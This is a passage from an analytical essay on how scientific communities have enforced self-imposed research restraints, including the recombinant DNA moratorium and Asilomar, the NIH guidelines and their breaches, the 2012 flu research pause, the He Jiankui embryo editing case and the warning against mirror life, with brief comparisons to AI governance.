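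AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* credits social norms with much of the restraint on geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, especially where enforceable regulation backed those norms. Ethics boards, for example, could stop a vaccine trial, and they had strong reason to be cautious because people would blame them far more for approving a disaster than for blocking a success.

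Geoengineering is the most useful of the three for professional bodies, because much of the restraint came from scientists themselves. They treated research on cooling the planet as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal went against it. A small scientific community had kept up the norm for a long time without formal penalties, but one prestigious member was able to end it. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

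AI Impacts said its biggest doubt was whether the people who held back would have captured much of the benefit. Geoengineering might save the world trillions of dollars a year, but no company could charge the world for it. The temptation that anyone resisted, G in the inequality, may therefore have been modest and far smaller than the headline value. With AI, companies expect to collect a large part of the value.

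A more basic problem is that both projects selected cases in which people showed restraint. Suppose the public disliked 24 of 30 technologies that people held back and 56 of 70 that they built. Someone who studied only the first group might conclude that public dislike causes restraint, even though it was equally common in both groups, at 80%. Without comparable cases in which restraint failed, the projects' cases can suggest causes but can't show how much any of them mattered.

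Maas pointed to the opposite bias, that people may underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember abandoned weapons plans less than weapons that were built. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that AI governance researchers similarly tend to draw warnings from the failed Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Maas also argued that observers explain restraint away by deciding afterwards that the technology would never have worked.

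Some technologies that appear to have been held back would not have succeeded anyway. Maas attributed the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. He has also described a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more analysis. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend comparing several historical analogies, including where they fail, because commentators rely too heavily on one famous episode. This is sensible, but adding cases won't remove selection bias if researchers keep choosing them for their outcome.

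Maas and AI Impacts both doubted that their cases transfer neatly to AI. Maas noted that restraint came more easily when a technology took a long and uncertain time to complete, with nothing profitable to sell before then, and when a single institution controlled it. AI Impacts observed that a nuclear plant is recognisable early in its construction, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine.

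### Seven conditions and how to test them

The theories and cases suggest seven conditions for enforcing a norm. No study has established them as a set, and they are best treated as questions to ask of each historical case.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Agreement on the hazard | Could most practitioners name the same forbidden act, and did they think it dangerous? |
| Known membership | Could someone have listed nearly everyone able to do the work? |
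| Visible breaches | Would others probably have learned of a breach in time to act on it? |
| A lever | Could the body withhold something whose loss, multiplied by the chance of punishment, exceeded the gain? |
| Bearable cost | What did a typical member give up, for how long, and did anyone compensate them? |
| Few substitutes | If every member had refused, who else could have done the work, and how soon? |
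| Outside backing | Did a government, funder or employer add penalties of its own, or did it reward people who broke the norm? |

Agreement makes the other conditions easier to meet. A body can't punish a breach that its members can't define, and members won't report colleagues for something they consider harmless. Agreement need not be unanimous, since enforcement exists for the people who disagree. The condition that membership be known comes from Ostrom's first principle and from the unilateralist's curse, because every unknown person who can do the work adds to the number who could go ahead alone.

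A professional body's power to deter depends on its chance of detecting violations multiplied by the severity of its penalties. It deters nobody if it cannot detect violations or can only respond to them with a letter. A body that is weak on one can sometimes compensate with the other, up to the limit of what its members stand to lose.

What members give up by keeping a norm overlaps with the lever, because it is also what they would gain by breaking the norm. It should be tested separately because the professional body can change it. Members give up less under a one-year ban on one kind of experiment than under an open-ended ban on a whole field, and a fund for people who lose their jobs reduces the loss further.

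A body can meet the first five conditions and still fail to prevent the work if people outside it can do the work instead. The test for substitutes therefore assumes that every member complies. Outside backing may then decide whether the norm prevents the work, since a government can extend it to people who never joined and inspect places that a learned society can't enter. A government can also undo the norm by paying for the forbidden work. Aidinoff and Kaiser studied nuclear weapons, biotechnology and forensic science, and concluded that policing by the experts alone was inadequate in all three.

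The answers should be based on what people knew when they adopted the norm. Anyone who knows the outcome will be tempted to call the lever strong if the moratorium held and to see many substitutes if it collapsed.

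## The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 to 1976, and its enforcement

People who think scientists can restrain themselves usually cite the pause in recombinant DNA research that began in July 1974. For about seven months, biologists held off on certain experiments because eleven colleagues had asked them to. Rules from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, then replaced the voluntary pause. The few known breaches of the NIH rules show much more about enforcement than the pause does, since it has no known breaches.

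### What biologists feared

To clone a gene in 1973, a biologist cut DNA with an enzyme that left matching ends, joined a fragment to a plasmid, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, so the bacteria multiplied the foreign gene as they grew.

The bacterium was usually *E. coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Biologists worried that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might infect a technician and then spread, and nobody knew how likely this was.

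Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned an experiment of this kind, to put DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*. In 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was indignant but dropped that part of the work. Mertz had her own doubts. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), she did not want to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people".

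One phone call was enough while only a few laboratories could do the work. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found a much simpler method, which in Berg's words "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists kept phoning Berg for materials, and some had given no thought to the dangers of what they planned. A student in Berg's own laboratory helped Cohen and Boyer clone frog genes without Berg's knowledge.

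### Two kinds of experiment

In June 1973 Boyer described the new method at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting of specialists. A majority of the attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The two chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), wrote that biologists might eventually create "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They asked for a committee to study the problem but did not ask anyone to stop work. *Science* published their letter that September.

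The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee, which met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. Its own letter appeared in July in three leading journals. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** building plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, when those strains did not already have it. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
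- **Type 2:** joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

For other animal DNA, such as frog genes, they asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they had little experimental evidence of the potential danger, and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

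The request was easy to comply with. A biologist could tell whether a planned experiment fell under it, most research could continue, and the meeting gave people a rough idea of when the pause would end. The signers also gave something up. Cohen and Boyer had invented the method, and David Baltimore put aside polio studies that would have used it. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, also signed. He had suggested announcing the meeting, partly to keep the delay short.

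### Whether everyone complied

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that scientists universally observed the pause, although many had protested it. Grace (2015) reached the same conclusion in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for an AI safety institute. Cook-Deegan was more careful in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, and wrote that there were no known violations.

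A breach of the moratorium in 1974 could have stayed secret. The experiments fitted on a laboratory bench, and the letter calling for the moratorium required neither inspections nor reporting. Even under the stricter rules of 1977, a breach at UCSF stayed out of the press for about half a year. But molecular biologists mostly wanted credit for discoveries, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. Secret work was therefore worth less to them than it would be to a company that could sell the product.

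It is also unclear whether anyone was enforcing the norm. The letter threatened no penalty. Cook-Deegan attributes the restraint at first to real concern about the hazard, and soon afterwards to a fear that breaches would make the public lose trust in the field. Scientists who held back because the hazard concerned them were persuaded rather than forced. Those who protested but complied anyway are better evidence of enforcement. They probably complied because eleven of the most eminent people in the field would have disapproved if they hadn't, but nobody tested this by openly defying the eleven.

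### Agreement at Asilomar

The promised meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. The 155 participants were 83 people from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 journalists, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. Attendance was by invitation. Most of the scientists were doing or planning this research, or had been picked by the people running the sessions, so the meeting was largely practitioners deciding on rules for themselves.

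Small panels of specialists had drafted proposals beforehand, but the participants still disagreed about how large the risks were. Watson wanted to end the pause with or without guidelines. On the last evening, several lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable if someone got hurt, and Berg later said they "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers worked late into the night on a draft. The next morning participants debated it section by section, proposed amendments and voted by show of hands.

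An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume under safeguards. Grace names Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg as having voted against the organisers' document. Two of them had signed the letter seven months earlier. Settling the matter by a vote was close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

The central idea was to match the strength of containment to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

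| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Also no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Cloning genes from cold-blooded animals, if the product is not known to be dangerous |
| Moderate | Also gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory | Cloning genes from mammals or most animal viruses |
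| High | Also air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of all waste and exhaust air | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |

A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The participants also agreed to share safer bacteria and plasmids freely as people developed them, which made it easier to comply.

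The biologists spent much less effort on how to deal with violators. The organisers cut one section of their draft because participants had not discussed it and it applied mainly to American institutions. They still thought a plan for monitoring compliance would be useful, so they outlined one in an appendix to their report. The biologists had agreed on a detailed norm but had no means of their own to enforce it.

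### Where the enforcement came from

NIH provided the means of enforcement. Its new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met on the day the Asilomar conference ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

The guidelines made the scientist in charge of each project responsible for supervising staff and reporting safety problems in writing to NIH and the university's biosafety committee. Researchers could use only plasmids that NIH had certified for the type of experiment. If they broke the rules, NIH could suspend or end their grants. By 1980 the guidelines also covered recombinant DNA work that NIH had not paid for, if the institution behind it received NIH support.

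This was a much stronger lever than any learned society had, because most university laboratories could not have run for long without grants.

The case of Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School is the best evidence that the norm worked on people who disagreed with it. Thomas had sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines, and he called the dangers "imaginary". In late 1977 an environmental group found that NIH had no formal safety agreement on file for his experiments. NIH froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it and Harvard investigated. They found a bureaucratic muddle but no breach of the guidelines, and the researchers in his laboratory reported none either. Thomas thought the norm was silly but seems to have kept it anyway, like Lena in the earlier example. His case also shows that NIH could punish people who had broken no safety rule.

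The second pressure came from Congress, whose members had introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA by 1978. One 1977 proposal carried fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. According to Cook-Deegan, NIH director Donald Fredrickson's attitude was that scientists who disliked the advisory committee should try what Congress had in mind. The threat of a harsher law gave biologists a reason to want their colleagues to follow the existing rules.

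It also gave them a reason to keep quiet about colleagues who didn't.

### The insulin race

In early 1977 several groups were competing to clone the insulin gene. The UCSF team wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid that worked better than the older ones. NIH's advisory committee gave it provisional approval in mid-January, but the NIH director still had to certify it. Colleagues telephoned the news to Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich apparently did not know that approval and certification were different, and started work.

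At a laboratory meeting on 4 February, Ullrich learned that the plasmid had not been certified. The experiments went on until at least 3 March, by which time he had cloned the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene to be cloned. William Rutter, who headed the department, then telephoned NIH's deputy director. Rutter later testified that the two decided against formal disclosure and agreed that the team would destroy the clones. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a plasmid that NIH certified in April. UCSF announced its success in May without mentioning the breach.

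The head of the university's biosafety committee heard rumours that month from a laboratory technician, not from the scientists in charge. The NIH office that ran the guidelines learned of the breach only on 9 September, when a reporter from *Science* called to ask about it. A Senate hearing followed, but the investigations at UCSF and NIH ended with no further action.

No one was in danger. Tests later showed that pBR322 was safer than the plasmids researchers were allowed to use, and NIH certified it that July. But the reporting system failed at each step, and there was no official penalty.

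The rewards, by contrast, were growing. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the UCSF group had finished so quickly under the rules, when a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory where Ullrich worked, was also in talks that March with Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded the year before. Goodman's notes record an offer of salaries, supplies and shares. A few days later he wrote: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

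Those notes came out in a patent lawsuit between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly. In 1995 the trial judge concluded that the team had knowingly kept using the plasmid after the February meeting, had kept the cloned DNA, and had published data from it as if they came from the approved plasmid. The university appealed, and several of the facts were still in dispute when Cook-Deegan wrote. Walter Gilbert, whose Harvard group had competed in the insulin race, was the expert who matched the published sequences to the earlier experiments. Rivals can be good monitors because they know what is plausible and stand to gain from checking, but Gilbert's check came almost two decades late.

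### Martin Cline's experiments abroad

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), received a much heavier penalty. In May 1979 he asked the university's human-subjects committee for permission to try gene therapy on patients. After waiting more than a year without a decision, he went abroad in July 1980 and treated two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The UCLA committee rejected his proposal that month because it wanted more experiments on mice first. Cline had also said he would not use recombinant DNA, but then used it without telling the Israeli authorities beforehand.

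Rumours spread among blood researchers and reached an NIH scientist interested in gene therapy. When an NIH ethicist phoned Cline to ask about the experiments, he denied them. The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October.

*UCLA School of Medicine* (Departmental Appeals Board, 1982) lists the sanctions NIH imposed on Cline. One of its institutes withheld $162,283 in continued funding for his project on gene transfer in mice. NIH also required advance approval for any new work with human subjects or with recombinant DNA covered by the guidelines, and sent its report on the case to everyone at NIH who was funding him or would review his future applications. Cline argued that the UCLA committee had been slow and lacked expertise, and that using recombinant DNA had made no real biological difference. The board upheld the sanctions in August 1982, two years after the experiments.

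Cline also resigned as head of his department. Cook-Deegan thought the worst damage was to Cline's reputation, and that this was a fitting penalty because Cline had probably acted to improve it.

NIH was able to punish Cline through a grant for mouse research, even though he had paid for the experiments on patients mostly with other money. A funder that supports much of a scientist's work can therefore influence work it doesn't fund. Scientists served on the committee that investigated Cline and on the council that recommended cutting off the grant, but the government imposed the penalty. Breaking the rules on human subjects was a more serious offence than breaking the recombinant DNA guidelines, and it probably explains much of the penalty's severity. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what would have happened to someone who broke only the guidelines.

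### Companies and the Cambridge city council

NIH couldn't withhold grants from companies that didn't take its money. Singer (1977) urged in a March letter that the guidelines apply to all recombinant DNA research, including work in private industry. Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed them voluntarily. That may well be true, since a scandal at a company would have helped the bills in Congress, but nobody was checking companies the way NIH could check a university.

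A city could regulate research that NIH could not. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA on the day NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony.

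In February 1977 the council unanimously passed an ordinance based on the board's recommendations. The board had asked for more than NIH did, including a city biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, according to Aidinoff and Kaiser. Many scientists had dreaded this kind of outside control, but Cambridge went on to become a centre of the biotechnology industry. Aidinoff and Kaiser give the ordinance some of the credit because it set clear rules and won public trust. One city's success can't establish that the ordinance helped, particularly when the city contains Harvard and MIT, but it is evidence against the fear that local regulation would drive research away.

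### Relaxing the rules

In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, which pointed out that more than 250 studies had used recombinant DNA with no sign of harm to people or the environment. He never published it because the political pressure was already easing. Biologists had lobbied hard against the bills, Kennedy withdrew support for his own, and Congress never passed a law on the subject. NIH loosened its guidelines by the end of that year. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

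These revisions probably helped keep compliance high. Cook-Deegan suspected that scientists would have broken more burdensome or less flexible guidelines more often, because the danger came to look more speculative while the rewards kept growing. A professional body that can't relax its rules as evidence comes in will end up enforcing rules that its own members think are pointless.

### Criticisms of Asilomar as a model

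The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. The campaign site GMWatch (2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told the scientists at the time that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their work against its benefits because that was a decision for society.

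In the organisers' defence, they had four days, and the participants could barely agree on laboratory safety. Biologists could test whether a weakened strain of *E. coli* survives outside the laboratory, but no experiment would have told them whether people should alter human embryos. Grace reports that Baltimore later thought natural organisms still make more promising weapons than engineered ones, so leaving weapons out may have done little harm. Even so, this defence implies that practitioners agree much more easily on the accidents they might cause themselves than on what others might do with their discoveries.

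Another criticism, for which there is a good deal of evidence, is that the scientists were mainly protecting their autonomy. Berg told Congress that proposals to control the content and methods of research would stifle creativity, and the biologists' lobbying helped to defeat the bills. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy is more the approach to scientific self-regulation it gave form to than its specific rules. But self-interest doesn't make a norm ineffective. Fear of losing their freedom gave biologists a reason to follow the rules even if they doubted the hazard, and a norm needs such reasons once the people bound by it start to have doubts. Self-interest becomes a problem when it leads scientists to hide breaches, as seems to have happened at UCSF.

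Watson came to think the whole exercise had been needless. He called the pause "a silly emotional response" and himself a "jackass" for signing the letter. He was right that the feared epidemics never came, but the signers had to decide in 1974, before the evidence existed. Suppose they had seen one chance in 10,000 that the deferred experiments would kill a million people. The expected toll would have been 100 deaths, so a seven-month delay that removed the danger would have been worthwhile unless it did more harm than that. Watson could reply that one in 10,000 was far too high, and nobody could have proved him wrong. His argument is stronger against the years of restrictions that followed, when the rules still held back useful research despite growing evidence of safety.

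Opinion of the 1975 Asilomar meeting was still divided in February 2025, when 300 people from six continents met there for its fiftieth anniversary. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Luis Campos, a Rice University historian and one of the organisers, described three competing accounts of the original meeting. In one it was a model of responsible self-government, in another a needless disruption of science, and in the third an elitist exercise that shut out other people. This time the organisers put biological weapons and artificial intelligence on the agenda. Cohen (2025), in *Fifty years after 'Asilomar,' scientists meet again to debate biotech's modern-day threats*, describes some 75 participants gathering on the beach by moonlight to give the original conference a symbolic burial.

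*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) credits the NIH guidelines with four decades of successful self-regulation and stresses how open the scientists were to other disciplines, the press and the public. It adds that nobody has replicated that openness, which is a reason for caution about using the case as a model. "Self-regulation" is also a generous term, because a government agency issued the rules and backed them with its grants.

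### The seven conditions

The voluntary pause and the NIH rules need separate scores.

| Condition | Pause, July 1974 to February 1975 | NIH rules, from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the hazard | Mostly met: two clearly defined types of experiment, with a vocal minority opposed | Weakened as evidence of safety grew |
| Known membership | Mostly met: a small field, though the method was spreading fast | Met for grant holders, but not for companies |
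| Visible breaches | Poor: small experiments and no inspections | Poor: gossip and reporters exposed both known breaches |
| A lever | Reputation only, and untested | Strong for anyone who needed NIH grants |
| Bearable cost | Met: a narrow request with an end in sight | Mostly met, because NIH kept relaxing the rules |
| Few substitutes | Mostly met: laboratories abroad joined in, and there was little industry | Weakening as companies entered the field |
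| Outside backing | Moderate: the National Academy of Sciences endorsed the request | Strong: NIH, some cities and the threat of a federal law |

The pause did well on cost and substitutes, which probably mattered most. Its means of enforcement were weak and breaches were hard to detect, but in the autumn of 1974 hardly anyone was offering biologists money to do type 1 or type 2 experiments. By the spring of 1977, a company was offering shares to a scientist whose laboratory had cloned insulin, and the norm needed the backing of NIH grants. If the pause had begun three years later, when Genentech was already hiring, a letter signed by eleven scientists might not have been enough to sustain it.

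## Later pauses in the life sciences: flu research, embryo editing and mirror life

Biologists have tried to repeat the 1974 pause at least three times. In 2012 a group of flu researchers suspended some of their own experiments. From 2015 geneticists broadly agreed that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but a Chinese scientist did within three years. Since 2024 biologists have been asking each other not to build mirror life, organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things.

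### The flu pause of 2012

In late 2011 two laboratories, run by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, were about to publish studies of how the H5N1 bird flu virus might start spreading between mammals. On 20 December the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to print only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A month later Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012), in *Pause on avian flu transmission research*, announced a voluntary 60-day halt. The 39 signers included Fouchier and Kawaoka. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, called suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of" and named the recombinant DNA moratorium as the only other American case.

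The Independent reported that the signers described their laboratories as safe, but acknowledged public concern about an accidental or deliberate release and wanted to give governments time for discussion. They did not concede that their work was too dangerous. Unlike the biologists of 1974, they seem to have paused largely to keep the public's permission to continue, which is a weaker reason for restraint once the outcry fades.

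According to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, Michael Osterholm, who sat on the board that had advised the government about the two papers, praised the pause but thought it "overambitious" to expect an international plan within 60 days. He was right, and the researchers extended the pause. By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) were arguing in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists with their governments' approval should resume the research. But countries had not agreed on safeguards. Dutch advisers still accepted the enhanced level-3 containment in Rotterdam, while Canada required level 4, the highest.

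The pause ended in January 2013, about a year after it began. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, the researchers argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway. No breach of the pause had become public, but the decision that the safeguards were adequate was made by the researchers who wanted to do the experiments.

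US-funded scientists still had to wait for the US government to set its conditions, and from then on the government made the main decisions. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The halt lasted until December 2017, when the health department began reviewing each such proposal before funding it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt until officials had written stricter rules. Under that order, an institution can lose its federal life-science grants for up to five years if one of its researchers violates it, so universities have a strong reason to watch their staff. Trump also told officials to plan controls on privately funded research, which grant conditions don't cover.

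Baskin and colleagues listed the 2014 funding halt among the events that make scientific self-regulation look like a failure, but they rejected that conclusion. Former members of the US biosecurity advisory board wrote in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that well-informed people in debates over dual-use research often could not agree, because weighing risks against benefits involves questions of value. If so, the flu researchers might not have agreed on whether to continue even after a longer pause.

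### He Jiankui and the embryo-editing norm

A person born from an edited embryo can pass the edit to their descendants. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington stated that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to make a baby until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the use. They said laboratory research on embryos could continue. The organisers could not punish anyone who ignored the statement.

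In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third edited embryo also led to a birth. People saw He Jiankui as both a hero and a villain, Foong (2025) recalls in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a summary of a talk by the lawyer Hank Greely. As in the example from Bostrom and colleagues, the work went ahead because one person judged the matter differently.

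Several scientists had known for months. In April 2018, He Jiankui told Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised his company, about a pregnancy, according to e-mails obtained by the Associated Press. Mello replied that he disapproved, but he did not make the news public and stayed on as an adviser until after the births. Matthew Porteus of Stanford University later said that he had learned of the plan early that year and had spent half an hour or more explaining why it was wrong. Their attempts at persuasion failed. To stop the experiment, one of them would have had to report it, and it was far from clear to whom.

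It was the state that punished He Jiankui. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally, and China later added a specific offence to its criminal code. This must have given other scientists in China more reason not to do the same. But the sentence came after the births, and Foong reports that He, now free, is doing gene-editing research again without government support.

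Scientists then argued about whether to call for a formal ban. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, proposed a moratorium in *Nature*. Governments would forbid clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each country could then allow particular uses after public notice and debate. David Baltimore, who had led the Asilomar meeting with Berg and others and chaired the group that organised the 2015 summit, opposed the word "moratorium" because he thought firm rules would be too hard to adapt as the science changed.

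Both men thought it was too early to make edited babies. I think the case for a moratorium is stronger on enforcement, because a scientist who must satisfy a list of conditions can persuade himself that he has, while a ban with a fixed end date leaves much less to his judgment. Baltimore's worry about bans without an end date is fair, but the 2019 proposal included an end date.

Professional societies eventually took up the idea. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and an industry group called for a ten-year halt (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). In its own statement, ISCT (2025) cited a lack of evidence on safety, the few cases in which patients would need the technique, and the lack of ethical consensus. BioNews noted that the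 call has no legal force. Its backers also gave up little by making it, because most of them work on treatments that change a patient's own cells, not those of the patient's descendants, and a scandal over edited babies could hurt their business.

Most of the people a halt would hurt are outside those societies. By late 2025 at least three American startups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working towards editing embryos, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), the societies responded to news of such companies by repeating their call and asking for enforceable global rules. In August, Smith and Hunt (2026) made the case again in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. Two months later the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson asked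 for standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

Meanwhile, embryo editing is improving. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. This kind of laboratory work doesn't break any norm, but each advance weakens the safety argument that much of the agreement depends on.

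### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. The main fear, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), is that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, so it could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment.

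Not long ago, mirror life was an attractive research goal. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work (Ireland, *Danger in the mirror*, 2026). Chemists had pointed out the danger as early as 1992, but few people took it seriously while the technology was remote.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), an article for MIT Technology Review, describes how the researchers changed their minds. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began studying the risk with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the specialists he consulted could find one. Through late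 2023 and early 2024 a growing group set out to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, said he started "feeling ill" as he realised where twenty years of his work might lead.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* lists the signers, who include Adamala, Glass and the genome pioneers George Church and Craig Venter. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

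That is an impressive result, but persuasion produced it, so it says little about whether these scientists could restrain a colleague who disagreed.

Others have since added some pressure. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after the February 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have announced they won't fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and a UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists and officials met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and planned a meeting in Singapore for autumn 2026. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium where members of a Japanese society for synthetic-cell research debated regulation. An international panel is preparing policy recommendations. Its four chairs include the president of the European Research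 Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Both could plausibly influence which research gets funded.

Even so, Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland in February 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium. He thought a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life should be uncontroversial. In July, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that no group was known to be trying to build it. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still put mirror life ten to thirty years away.

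The harder disagreement is about the steps before a complete organism. Adamala and others would stop short of making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because they think getting from there to a complete organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, replies that such ribosomes could produce useful medicines and are still far from a living thing. Fady would rather nobody made them, but could accept their use outside cells if nobody ever took the next step.

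Some scientists also doubt that mirror life is hazardous. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin argued in the Scientific American article *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary ones. Others note that the immune system already recognises some sugars in both mirror forms. So the norm has wide support where it forbids something nobody can do yet, but much less where it would stop current research.

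### Why halting early costs less

The closer a technology is to completion, the more its developers stand to gain by breaking a norm against it. Suppose the finished technology would earn them $100 million. If it is twenty years away and has a one-in-ten chance of working, the project is worth about $3.8 million today at a discount rate of 5% a year. A year before completion, with a 90% chance of success, it is worth about $86 million. If violators face a one-in-four chance of punishment, a penalty worth a little over $15 million would deter them at the early stage, but the later stage would require one worth more than $340 million. The gap is wider once research costs are included, because someone who starts early still has to pay nearly all of them.

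An early halt also comes before anyone has built a career, a company or a lobby on the work. Berg thought this helped explain why the first Asilomar meeting succeeded. Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* quotes him as saying that scientists had settled the issue "before an entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition developed", and that the same model would work less well for technologies tied to economic interests. The flu researchers, by contrast, had already finished their studies and wanted to continue this line of work.

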